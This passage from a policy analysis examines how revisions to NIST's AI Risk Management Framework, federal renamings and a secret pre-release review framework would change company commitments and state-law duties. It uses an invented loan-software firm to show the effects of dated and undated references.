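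NIST's Digital Identity Guidelines (SP 800-63-4), which cover how agencies check that people online are who they claim to be, are one example of such an edit in finished form. The August 2024 draft treated equity as a separate topic, alongside privacy and usability. The final version of August 2025 drops the equity heading and discusses "customer experience" instead. Both versions provide for trusted referees, trained staff who help applicants lacking the usual evidence of identity, and these applicants are among the people the equity text was about. NIST changed the stated reason more than it changed this particular practice, which a word search would not show. The same may not be true of every provision, and only a line-by-line comparison can settle that.

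### What the 2020 statute requires

Congress limited what NIST can delete by requiring the agency to define certain aspects of trustworthiness, including fairness and bias. An edition that left either undefined would not comply with 15 U.S.C. 278h-1, which the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 added to the U.S. Code.

NIST seems to be required to tell organizations to test for bias too, though this is less certain. The same section also requires the framework to provide methods for assessing whether AI systems are trustworthy, so if fairness is an aspect of trustworthiness, a framework with no way to assess it looks incomplete. On a narrower reading, NIST only has to define fairness, so it could keep a definition in the first half of the framework and drop Measure 2.11. Even if the broader reading is right, it isn't obvious who could sue NIST over an incomplete voluntary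 document.

Congress did not name misinformation, climate change or workforce diversity in the statute, so NIST could fairly easily obey both the statute and the White House by rewording Govern 3 and Map 1.2, perhaps removing Measure 2.12, and leaving fairness and bias alone. Cutting Measure 2.11, which covers fairness and bias, would go beyond the wording of the White House's instruction and what the statute comfortably allows.

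NIST must also collaborate with outside organizations on updates. Congress didn't specify how many workshops or drafts that requires, but if NIST posted a finished text without consulting anyone outside the agency, critics could reasonably object to the process, whatever they thought of the edits.

### Restoring neutrality or removing harms

The White House gives free speech as its reason for the edits. Just before the instruction, it writes that government policy should not interfere with free expression, and that AI bought by the government should reflect truth "rather than social engineering agendas". On this view, the edits make a technical text neutral again.

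This argument is most persuasive for Govern 3. Its heading concerns the makeup of a company's workforce, while nearly everything else in the Core is about AI systems and managing their risks. NIST had a technical reason for including it, since someone with a different background is more likely to notice an assumption that the rest of the team shares. But the phrase "varied backgrounds" would serve that purpose, and a company can disagree with a hiring policy while caring a great deal about whether its models work.

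The White House's position on misinformation also has some merit. Somebody has to decide what counts as false, and if a federal agency names misinformation as a risk, companies may feel pressed to suppress lawful opinions. Deleting the word would still leave some false output covered, because the profile separately lists confabulation, a model's habit of confidently stating invented things, such as a made-up drug dose. But the deletion might remove guidance on people using a model to produce deceptive material at scale. This is a recognized harm that companies can often detect from patterns of use without judging anyone's opinions.

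The neutrality argument is weaker for the environment. Measure 2.12 covers assessing and documenting the environmental impact of training and managing models. An engineer can record how much electricity a training run used without taking a view on climate policy, and the subcategory doesn't mention climate change. A lender whose model rejects good applicants because of their race has a faulty model as well as a legal problem, so removing the test for that bias would not make the text more neutral in any useful sense.

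The Action Plan is also inconsistent about keeping NIST out of political content. Directly after the edits to the framework and a change to procurement rules, it directs NIST's testing center to examine Chinese models for alignment "with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". The center's staff therefore have to judge a model's answers about politics. Detecting a foreign government's censorship is quite different as a matter of policy from labeling an American's opinion false, but both tasks require a view about which answers are slanted.

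Neither description fits the whole instruction. The wording on workforce diversity could be removed with little loss to risk management, but cutting the tests for bias or environmental impact would remove checks on things that companies can measure and that affect people.

### New names and numbers

Some changes leave the content alone but make documents harder to find and compare. The largest is Executive Order 14434, issued in September 2026, which renames AI "super intelligence". According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the order applies to new correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. Earlier regulations, contracts and technical documents keep their wording unless an agency changes them, so AI RMF 1.0 keeps its title. A new edition would probably be renamed because the order covers non-statutory documents like the framework,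 although the law behind it still calls for a framework on "artificial intelligence".

The order defines super intelligence by pointing to the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, so the scope is the same. *The government stops saying AI* (Inside the Suits, 2026) adds that agencies have no deadline for switching, so a page that still uses "AI" is not late. The definition could change later. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president's science adviser had 60 days, until November 28, to draft a new legal definition. The draft goes to the president, and only Congress can enact it.

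Until then, readers have to cope with two meanings of "superintelligence." *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) points out that the industry usually uses the term for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field. In federal documents, it now also covers a bank's fraud filter. A compliance officer who searches for the term will find passages about extreme future risks in a developer's safety policy, but guidance on ordinary software on a federal site.

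Federal agencies are not consistent in their terminology. Giella found a State Department page that describes a program as a "Super Intelligence" effort and then uses "AI" four times. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government does. Anyone searching government documents will need both terms for years, and a company with operations in California will probably have both in its own files.

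NIST is also renumbering its documents. Its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning systems, a widely used list of the ways people can poison, trick or steal from a model, used to belong to the NIST AI 100-2 series. On November 9, NIST (2026) released a new draft under the same title, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, but numbered it SP 2400-102, with comments due by December 18. The catalog record for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) has "SI systems" in the abstract but "artificial intelligence" among the keywords, so a search for that keyword still finds it.

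The draft has new technical content as well as a new number and the term "SI" in place of "AI". It concentrates on attacks against agentic systems, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and has a separate index for them. This is the part most likely to matter to an engineer. The best way to compare the draft with the old taxonomy is to replace "SI" with "AI" in a working copy first, so that only changes of substance show up as differences.

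The AI RMF is NIST AI 100-1, next to the old taxonomy in NIST's numbering. If NIST renumbers it the same way, the next edition could appear as SP 2400-101. That is only a guess, but it is a good reason not to rely on an alert for "NIST AI 100-1" or "AI RMF 1.1".

### The testing center

NIST's center for frontier AI has had three names in three years. Under President Biden it was the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and it became CAISSI in 2026. A promise in a company policy to share test results with "the US AI Safety Institute" now uses an outdated name, though the successor is easy to identify.

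The center's mission changed along with its name in 2025. The Action Plan gives it work that has little to do with the safety of American models, such as evaluating Chinese ones. The plan also has the center help other agencies evaluate the AI they use, meet with researchers at least twice a year, and work with the Pentagon's research agency on interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its outputs) and control methods. AGORA's copy of the plan lists these tasks as ways to speed up innovation and adoption, whereas the old institute presented its work as safety work.

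The center still tests for severe risks, though its name may suggest otherwise. Its November 2026 draft on measuring uplift addresses the question that frontier developers ask about biological weapons. But the center does not have the final say on which models count as dangerous enough for special treatment, and may never have had it. The president gave that decision to someone else in June 2026.

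### A framework outsiders cannot read

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave several departments 60 days to set up two things, including a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross it. The commerce secretary has only a consulting role, through the director of NIST.

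The other was a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model in progress is covered and, if it is, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government then choose together which partners get early access. The order states that nothing in this part authorizes a mandatory license or permit for new models.

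The White House met its deadline and announced in early August that the framework was done. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. It also reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, and that the framework itself was unclassified but would not be made public. More than a month later, CBS News reported that the White House had still not released it.

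Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that had requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act, sued on September 1. Within two weeks, the government responded with 132 pages of records that revealed very little (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The two sides then reached an agreement about key documents, but the administration declined to produce them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

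Outsiders know about the document mostly from the list of records the government withheld on October 30. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes that list. The framework is a seven-page file called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31, 2026. Another 28 records are messages to AI developers, nearly all of them emails, that name partners cleared for early access to a covered model. They are dated from June 25 to September 17, so the government was apparently clearing partners more than a month before it finished the framework.

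The list also seems inconsistent with the White House's reported statement in August that the text was unclassified. One of the grounds for withholding the seven pages is Exemption 1, which protects properly classified national security information. Either the government classified some of the text after August, or the earlier description was incomplete.

Critics doubt that the arrangement is voluntary. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), written for Protect Democracy, argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. The order rules out compulsory licensing, which counts against this claim. But a developer that sells to the government may not feel free to refuse a request from the National Security Agency, and the emails show that officials are clearing partners. Without the seven pages, outsiders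 cannot tell how much choice a developer has or what happens if it refuses.

This makes a company's participation in the framework very hard to assess. A developer could cite the document by title and date, as precisely as it would cite AI RMF 1.0, and its customers would still not know what it had agreed to do. Customers can instead ask whether the developer gave the government access to a particular model, for how many days, and whether the developer changed anything before release as a result.

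## Working out what a revision does to a commitment

When NIST publishes a revised AI RMF, some companies that cite it will find that what they've committed to has changed without any decision on their part, while other companies' commitments will stay the same. The difference depends on a few words in each commitment, so a reader can work out much of the effect before the new text appears.

### Dated, undated and broken references

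A dated reference keeps its content when the standard is revised. A company that promised to follow "AI RMF 1.0" must still follow what NIST wrote in January 2023, but that promise becomes outdated. NIST wrote version 1.0 before companies were running AI agents at scale, so a company could keep its promise while ignoring what people have learned about agents since. A date also covers only one document, so if a company promised to follow "AI RMF 1.0 and its Playbook", the Playbook part of the promise can still change.

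When a company's commitment cites a standard without a date, the commitment changes whenever the standard does. Electropedia, an online dictionary of technical terms, defines this kind of citation in its entry *undated reference* (2013), which assumes that the drafter left out the date on purpose. A company may have left the date off its web page without thinking about it, and the company and its customers can then disagree in good faith about whether later editions count.

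When a document is renumbered, an outdated reference to it is often only a nuisance. The federal government recently renumbered a contract clause on basic computer security from 52.204-21 to 52.240-93. According to the law firm MSLaw, contractors should expect the same 15 requirements under the same title. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, still uses the old number on its page about cybersecurity certification, but a contractor who looks up that number will probably find the right text.

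The ambiguity is worse if the content moves too. If NIST withdrew the AI RMF and divided its material between two new documents, a promise to follow "NIST's AI risk framework" could refer to either, both or neither. The federal switch to "super intelligence" adds to the ambiguity. If the next edition has neither "AI" in its title nor its old number, most readers would still treat it as the successor, but a company that wanted to escape its promise could argue that it isn't.

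None of this affects a commitment in the company's own words, like OpenAI's risk tiers.

The ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2021), which set the drafting rules for standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, allow an undated reference only to a complete document, and only if the writer can accept all future changes to it. A reference to a particular clause, table or figure needs a date, since a later edition may renumber or drop it. These rules don't bind NIST or the companies that cite it, but they are a useful test. A 72-row map cites numbered subcategories, so under ISO's rule it should name the edition. A company that cites "the latest AI RMF" should be willing to accept any future version.

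### The Pentagon and SP 800-171

In 2024, defense contractors had trouble with versions of NIST's Special Publication (SP) 800-171, for nonpolitical reasons. The publication lists security requirements for companies that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. The Defense Department relies on about 200,000 companies, and since 2016 it has required those that hold such information to meet 110 requirements, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

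The standard defense contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, required contractors to follow the version of NIST SP 800-171 "in effect at the time the solicitation ...", meaning when the government invited bids. The version was therefore fixed for each contract but could change from one contract to the next. In spring 2024, NIST was about to publish Revision 3, which would have applied automatically to every new defense contract with the clause.

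Contractors were not ready. Lockheed Martin's *Cyber DFARS, NIST SP 800-171 and DOD's "Just-in-Time" Class Deviation* (2024) describes the move to Revision 3 as "a significant undertaking for the industry". The department was also planning a certification program, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), whose draft rule named Revision 2. Summit 7's *Crisis Averted* points out that contractors would have had to implement Revision 3 to satisfy the clause while maintaining Revision 2 to earn the certificate. Another year to prepare would only have postponed the problem, because the clause and the CMMC rule would still have cited different revisions.

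On May 2, 2024, the department issued a class deviation, a memo that tells contracting officers to depart from the standard text. ND-ISAC's *Class Deviation—Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* explains that the replacement clause named Revision 2 instead of whichever version was in effect. Clark Hill's *DOD Issues Class Deviation Regarding Cyber Security Requirements* notes that NIST published Revision 3 twelve days later.

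The department said it named Revision 2 to give industry time, but *Not So Fast, NIST* (2024), an analysis by the law firm Wiley, shows that the department had also objected to the content of Revision 3. Some requirements in Revision 3 leave blanks for agencies or companies to fill in, such as how often to repeat a review. The department expected to issue about 100,000 contracts a year that cite the standard, and said its officials couldn't fill in the blanks for each one. It also feared that different agencies would choose different values for the same contractor. Wiley doubted that the old clause could lawfully adopt new editions automatically.

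More than two and a half years later, the department still holds contractors to Revision 2. The 2024 memo is now listed in the Department of Defense's *2024 Class Deviations (Archived)*, but a July 2026 memo, the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), requires "baseline compliance with NIST SP 800-171 Rev 2". A department task force has since discussed moving toward Revision 3, according to Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, but nobody has approved the idea. NCMBC's *CMMC Updates* reports that a proposed government-wide rule on sensitive information is moving toward Revision 3. A company that sells to both the Pentagon and a civilian agency could therefore have to meet two baselines.

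Anyone checking this status needs to check which document a revision number refers to. By September 2026, the department had issued a "Revision 3" of its own July memo, which is unrelated to Revision 3 of SP 800-171. Hive Systems' *No, CMMC Wasn't Pushed to 2028* warns that one passage is easy to misread as a delay of the certification program until November 2028. The passage was reprinted from older text and did not have the margin bar that the department uses to mark changes.

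The Pentagon writes the contracts, so it could issue one memo to replace a moving reference. To make the same change, a software vendor whose contracts cite "the current AI RMF" would have to renegotiate with every customer, and some customers might prefer the new edition.

### One revision under three wordings

Larkfield is an invented company that sells software for screening loan applications. It has mapped one control, a specific practice that someone carries out and records, to each of the 72 subcategories in AI RMF 1.0. In this hypothetical example, NIST then publishes a new edition that removes four subcategories, leaves the other 68 unchanged and adds none. The four are those that NIST would cut or rewrite under the broadest reading of the White House's instruction.

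| Subcategory that NIST removes | Larkfield's control |
|---|---|
| Govern 3.1 | A panel from at least four departments approves each high-risk model |
| Map 1.2 | Staff record who helped describe a model's intended use, and their backgrounds |
| Measure 2.11 | Analysts compare approval rates by race, sex and level of education every quarter |
| Measure 2.12 | Engineers log how much electricity each training run takes |

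What Larkfield owes its customers depends on how it worded its promise:

| Larkfield's promise | Controls it owes before | Controls it owes after | What it must do to drop the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We maintain a control for every subcategory of AI RMF 1.0" | 72 | 72 | Change the promise |
| "We maintain a control for every subcategory of the current AI RMF" | 72 | 68 | Nothing |
| "We maintain the following controls, drawn from AI RMF 1.0", with a list | 72 | 72 | Change the list |

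If Larkfield cited "the current AI RMF", it can stop all four practices the day NIST publishes the new edition, without telling anyone, and still keep its promise. But if the new edition had added five subcategories, the same wording would commit Larkfield to 73 controls, and the company would be in breach on five of them until it put them in place.

The word "current" also doesn't specify a date. A customer who signed in 2025 could argue that it meant the edition in force at signing, so all 72 controls still apply. Larkfield could answer that it means the edition in force today. The Pentagon's old clause avoided this dispute by naming the date of the solicitation.

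Larkfield commits to 72 controls whether it cites "AI RMF 1.0" or lists the controls itself, but citing the framework lets it choose any control that achieves each outcome. Measure 2.11 sets no schedule for bias tests, so Larkfield could replace its quarterly comparison with an annual one without breaking the commitment. If it published the list, a customer could insist on the quarterly comparison. The customer could also check the list without finding an old copy of NIST's text.

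In the promise with a list, "drawn from AI RMF 1.0" only describes where the controls came from, so a revision to the framework need not change the promise. That protection depends on how Larkfield writes each entry. If the entry on bias reads "fairness testing in line with Measure 2.11", the customer again needs NIST's document to know what was promised. Because the entry cites a subcategory without naming the edition, the old dispute about dates can also return.

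### From a deleted subcategory to a dropped control

The table shows what Larkfield has committed to do, which may differ from what its staff keep doing. AI companies rarely publish their control budgets or internal audit plans, so the steps from a deleted subcategory to a dropped control are mostly inferred. Some of these steps have been documented at defense contractors.

The compliance analyst who keeps the map will probably notice first, when four controls have no matching subcategory in the new edition. The engineers who log electricity may not hear about it for months. Customers may be the last to notice, because the sentence on Larkfield's website hasn't changed.

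The deletion matters when managers set the next budget. Before it, the engineer who ran the electricity log could defend it by pointing out that the company had promised to follow a framework that included it. Now the engineer has to show that the log is worth the time. The controls most likely to be cut are those that have a small benefit spread over many people and that no other department wants.

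Contractors complain about the cost of controls even when their contracts require them. In July 2026, the Pentagon suspended the next phase of CMMC, in which outside assessors would have checked many contractors. It cited the cost to small businesses. According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), it also asked contractors what drove their costs and which SP 800-171 controls brought real security gains. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reported that, according to the department's chief information officer, more than half of respondents supported the pause. Many responses, in Hive Systems' summary, were about software licenses, specialized systems and documentation. These are largely costs of having the controls, not of proving it to an assessor. It is reasonable to infer, though the responses don't establish it, that a company would cut such controls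 sooner if the text they were based on disappeared.

Next year's audit could make the loss permanent. Auditors test a company against a list of criteria. If Larkfield's auditor builds that list from the new edition, it will have 68 items, nobody will check the other four, and the report will come back clean. If Larkfield had promised to follow AI RMF 1.0, the auditor should test all 72, but an audit firm that has updated its template for every client might still leave out the four and miss a breach.

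The CMMC suspension shows that a government can reduce checks on compliance without reducing what it requires. It halted outside assessments that were due to begin on November 10, 2026. Contractors that hold sensitive information must still meet all 110 requirements, but for now they assess themselves every three years and affirm their compliance each year, and the Department of War carries out selected assessments of its own. NCMBC argues that accurate self-assessments now matter more, because a signed affirmation is a statement to the government. The suspension may last, because the department has written it into a class deviation, which makes it more complicated to reverse, according to Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026).

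Evidence from defense contracting also suggests that companies implement controls less reliably when outside checks are weak. According to GAO, the Pentagon created CMMC after its inspector general found in 2019 that contractors were not consistently implementing security requirements. Those requirements were still current and were written into binding contracts. Companies would presumably be less consistent about a control that NIST has deleted and no auditor tests, though security rules for defense contractors are only a rough guide to bias tests at a software company.

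The quarterly comparison may lapse without anyone deciding to end it. The analyst who compares approval rates takes another job, and a manager who is short of staff doesn't reassign the work. Larkfield releases a new model, and nobody adds it to the comparison. The company has then broken its promise if it cited AI RMF 1.0 or published its own list, perhaps without anyone inside realizing, but not if it promised to follow "the current AI RMF". The stricter wordings give a customer grounds to complain, but they don't ensure that someone takes over the analyst's work.

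### When a practice has other reasons behind it

Many companies would keep most of these controls whatever NIST did, because they still have to satisfy customers, obey laws and make products that work. Larkfield's bias test looks fairly safe. US law forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex, so the banks that buy the software will probably keep asking for the results. NIST's revision of its Digital Identity Guidelines also supports the objection, since it removed the equity heading but kept the provision for trained staff to help people without the usual documents.

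The objection probably holds for most of the 72 subcategories, which cover things any careful company would want, such as knowing who can switch a system off. But it is weaker for some controls. Larkfield's finance team wants the total electricity bill, which it can get from the utility without a log for each training run. The panel from four departments may catch mistakes, but it also slows every release, and product managers who want faster releases will also attend the budget meeting.

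Even when a control has a good second reason behind it, the company may cut the control back to what that reason requires. Larkfield's analysts compare approval rates by race, sex and level of education. The lawyers will defend the comparisons by race and sex because lending law protects those traits. It doesn't protect education, so the company may drop that comparison and still truthfully tell customers that it tests for bias.

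Dropping a control can also be the right decision. If no one at Larkfield can give a reason for recording staff backgrounds except that NIST once recommended it, the time may be better spent on testing. Customers could reasonably accept the change if Larkfield told them about it. They can find out which controls are at risk by asking who inside the company would object if each one were dropped.

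## Finding the legal duties that remain

A company can keep its promise to customers and still break the law. If Larkfield, the invented maker of loan-screening software, promises to follow "the current AI RMF," a revision might let it drop its bias test. The banks that use the software would still have to obey the laws against discriminatory lending, which don't refer to NIST. A NIST revision changes a legal duty only if a law or contract refers to NIST's text, or if the law holds the company to one of its own documents that refers to that text.

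### California and New York

The California Legislature's frontier AI law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), reserves its main duties for large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or have started to, and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting their affiliates. Each must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, the first of which is incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". That clause doesn't name NIST or ISO or refer to the "latest version" of any standard, so a new edition of NIST's AI RMF wouldn't change the duty. The duty is also light, because a developer only has to describe its approach and can say that it makes little use of NIST's work.

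SB 53 is much stricter once the developer has written its framework. The developer must comply with it, and the state attorney general, who alone can sue, may seek up to $1 million for each violation. A voluntary standard can therefore become binding in California if a developer's framework commits to following it, even if the legislature never names it. OpenAI's statement that its approach is "informed by" the AI RMF gives the attorney general almost nothing to enforce. But if a developer wrote that it runs every test in the current AI RMF, it could stop running any test NIST removed and still comply with SB 53, and it would have to run any test NIST added or risk a penalty.

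It is unclear whether the law requires a developer to publish anything when NIST changes a text that the developer's framework cites without a date. A developer must review its framework at least once a year, and if it "makes a material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. After a NIST change, the developer could argue that it has nothing to publish because it hasn't edited its framework. The attorney general could answer that the law defines a framework as a set of documented protocols, and that the protocols are now different. Anyone relying on a developer's framework should therefore look for undated references and not wait for a notice of changes.

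Two other provisions of SB 53 make a quiet change riskier. A large developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its framework, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. The law also bars developers from retaliating against employees who work on critical safety incidents and report violations to the attorney general. An engineer who noticed that a promised test had lapsed could be the first to report it.

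SB 53 lets developers follow federal standards instead of the state's in only one area, the reporting of serious safety incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. A developer that chooses to follow the designated document violates California law if it fails to meet those standards. If federal officials later weakened the document below California's level, the office would have to revoke the designation, but developers could follow the weaker version until it did.

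New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties on January 1, 2027, so in December 2026 developers have no duties under it yet. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that the act's requirement for a published framework uses the same language as California's. The act therefore also refers to national and international standards generally, without specifying an edition. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

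Like California, New York lets developers follow a federal standard instead of the state's incident reporting rules, provided the federal standard stays substantially equivalent or stricter, but Davis Polk (2026) pointed out that no such standard existed. A bigger difference from California is that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write regulations, including further publication requirements. It could presumably require developers to name the editions they use, which neither statute does.

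### Texas and Colorado

A safe harbor is a legal rule that protects a company, wholly or partly, if it follows a named standard. Texas has had one in force since January 1, 2026. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* names the "most recent version" of the Generative AI Profile, a companion to the AI RMF, rather than the AI RMF itself. It also accepts "another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework". Following one of these protects a company only if it also discovered its violation through an internal review. A company that discovered the violation by testing, by getting feedback from someone else or by following a state agency's guidelines has the same protection without any framework.

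If NIST revised the profile, the Texas defense would be tied to the new version, and a company that had matched its program to the July 2024 text would have to check whether it still "substantially complies". The statute doesn't specify whether "most recent" refers to the date of the violation, of its discovery or of the lawsuit. A company that didn't want to follow the new profile could rely on ISO/IEC 42001, which almost certainly counts as a recognized framework. It is harder to predict whether the old profile would also count once NIST had replaced it.

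But the defense matters little to a company like Larkfield, and few companies would rebuild a risk program for it alone, because most of the Texas prohibitions require intent. The law forbids developing an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A disparate impact, where a practice falls harder on one group even if nobody meant it to, does not by itself prove that intent. Larkfield compares approval rates each quarter to find such impacts, so a bad result would not by itself put the company in breach of this law. The attorney general must also give a company 60 days to fix a problem before suing. Penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation and from $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one.

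Colorado General Assembly's *SB205* (2024) relied on NIST much more heavily. It required companies that used AI in important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, to run a risk program that was reasonable in light of ISO/IEC 42001, the "latest version" of the AI RMF, or a comparable framework. The act also included a defense for companies that found and fixed their own violations, which again referred to the "latest version" of the AI RMF. The defense joined the two standards with "and", so a company that wanted to use them apparently had to comply with both. Both provisions cited ISO/IEC 42001 without a year.

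The act had an untested weakness. Other frameworks counted only if they were at least substantially equivalent to the act's own requirements, but the most natural reading is that this condition did not apply to NIST's framework, which the act named. If NIST had deleted its guidance on bias, the revised framework would still have been the "latest version", even though the act's purpose was to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The attorney general could designate additional frameworks but had no stated power to remove NIST's.

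Colorado repealed the act before it took effect. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27, 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14. The original act was due to take effect on June 30 (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the replacement, mentions neither NIST nor ISO, so a NIST revision cannot change the duties it creates. It applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. A lender that uses software like Larkfield's will have to tell applicants about it beforehand, explain its role within 30 days of turning someone down, and offer a human review where that is commercially reasonable. Larkfield will have to give the lender a description of the software's intended uses, training data and known limitations, and tell it about material updates. But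 Colorado also dropped the requirement to run a risk program.

### Adopting text that nobody has written yet

When a legislature adopts the "latest version" of a document, it hands part of its lawmaking power to whoever writes the next version. Federal agencies mostly can't do this in their regulations. An agency may incorporate an outside publication by reference, giving it the force of law without reprinting it. But under 1 CFR Part 51, the rules of the Office of the Federal Register, the incorporation covers only the edition that the office approved, not later amendments. If a federal regulator had incorporated AI RMF 1.0 into a binding rule, NIST could rewrite the framework and the rule would stay the same until the regulator amended it.

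The restriction protects companies from surprise changes, but it also lets rules go out of date. Federal workplace safety regulations still cite some industry standards from the 1960s. Part 51 probably also causes problems for arrangements like the Pentagon's old undated clause on SP 800-171, because that clause was part of a regulation. Part 51 doesn't cover ordinary guidance, private contracts or state law.

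Some state courts impose a similar limit on their legislatures. In *State v. Dougall* (1977), the Washington Supreme Court considered a law that automatically controlled any drug newly controlled by the federal government, unless a state board objected. The court held that the legislature could adopt existing federal rules but not future ones. Courts in other states have been more willing to let laws incorporate future versions of an outside document, particularly where the outside body wrote it for its own purposes and not to fill in the state's law.

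The Texas defense would probably survive a challenge in most courts. In the Washington case, a federal decision could make someone a criminal under state law, whereas a new edition of NIST's profile can only change who qualifies for a defense. A company that dislikes the new text can also choose another framework, and NIST wrote the profile for general use, without Texas in mind. Colorado's 2024 act was somewhat more open to challenge, because the latest edition helped determine whether a company had met a duty.

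A court that objected to "most recent version" might keep the phrase but read it more narrowly, since courts often prefer to interpret a doubtful law in a way that saves it. The phrase could then mean the edition that existed when Texas passed the law in 2025, which is the July 2024 profile. A company that wants to be sure of the defense after a revision should therefore keep records showing how well it meets both editions. Keeping these records would be tedious, but much cheaper than arguing about delegation in court.

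### Whether federal law overrides the states

The state laws are under federal pressure. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. Canceling a state law takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, so the order can't do it alone. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the Justice Department could challenge the RAISE Act.

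In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed it from the budget bill. Texas passed its AI law while the proposal was still pending. In a signing message, the governor's office said that future federal law was uncertain and that the governor would instruct state agencies accordingly if Congress barred enforcement. As of early December 2026, Congress has apparently not passed a general law overriding state AI laws. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects state and federal legislation to increase sharply after the elections.

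Pressure can lead a state to change its law even when nothing overrides it. Holland & Knight (2026) connects Colorado's replacement act to months of legal and political pressure, including federal opposition and a lawsuit by the AI developer xAI. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) cautioned in May that the lawsuit could delay the replacement too. A company that cites NIST because a state law rewards doing so therefore depends on political processes both at NIST and in the state capital.

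SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. If that happened, California could no longer penalize a developer under SB 53 for ignoring its own framework. But the framework would still be on the developer's website, and older laws apply to what companies tell the public.

### Public claims to follow a standard

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act forbids deceptive business practices. The FTC treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. Section 5 doesn't require anyone to follow a voluntary standard, but a company that falsely claims to follow one can violate the law.

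The FTC applied this rule to a claim about encryption in 2016. For about two years, Henry Schein Practice Solutions had advertised that Dentrix G5, its office software for dentists, provided industry-standard encryption and helped them meet federal health privacy rules. According to the FTC's complaint, the software used a weaker way of scrambling data than the Advanced Encryption Standard, which NIST recommends, and the company knew this before it released the product. Under the federal rules, a practice that loses properly encrypted records doesn't have to notify its patients, so a dentist whose computer was stolen might have wrongly decided not to tell them. Schein agreed to pay $250,000, notify its customers and stop making misleading claims about encryption.

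Schein had not promised to follow any NIST document by name, but the FTC used NIST's recommendation as evidence of what "industry standard" would mean to a dentist. A vague claim can thus be enforceable if customers would take it to mean something definite. "Industry-standard encryption" easily meets that test, but "responsible AI in line with leading frameworks" probably doesn't, since two experts could disagree about what it required. Because Schein fell short of a standard that had stayed the same, the case doesn't show what the FTC would do if a standard changed and a company kept its old practices.

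The FTC's response to the collapse of the EU-US Safe Harbor agreement is a better guide to that. Under the agreement, American companies that publicly certified they followed a set of privacy principles could receive personal data from Europe. Despite its name, it was not a safe harbor for following a technical standard. More than 4,000 companies had joined by October 2015, when the Court of Justice of the European Union struck it down. The FTC then announced that it still expected companies to honor their commitments for data they had already received. It also told them to check that their privacy policies described what they actually did.

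The FTC held the companies to their promise even though they had lost the legal benefit that led them to make it. The FTC did the same after the same court struck down the successor agreement, Privacy Shield, in July 2020. Six months later, it accused the maker of Flo, a period-tracking app, of having violated Privacy Shield's principles while the company was a participant. The comparison with NIST isn't exact, because the European court removed the agreement's legal effect without rewriting the principles. These cases therefore resemble a government withdrawing a standard more than editing one. They do suggest that the government's withdrawal of support for a standard would be a poor defense for a company that still advertised its compliance.

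For Larkfield, the result depends on the wording of its claim. If Larkfield still promised on its website to have a control for each of the 72 subcategories of AI RMF 1.0 after dropping four of those controls, the claim would be false, even if NIST had since withdrawn version 1.0. A promise to follow "the current AI RMF" would still be literally true, but it could mislead by what it leaves out. If Larkfield had spent two years telling banks that following NIST meant testing for bias, and then stopped testing without telling them, the FTC could argue that the banks reasonably believed the tests were continuing.

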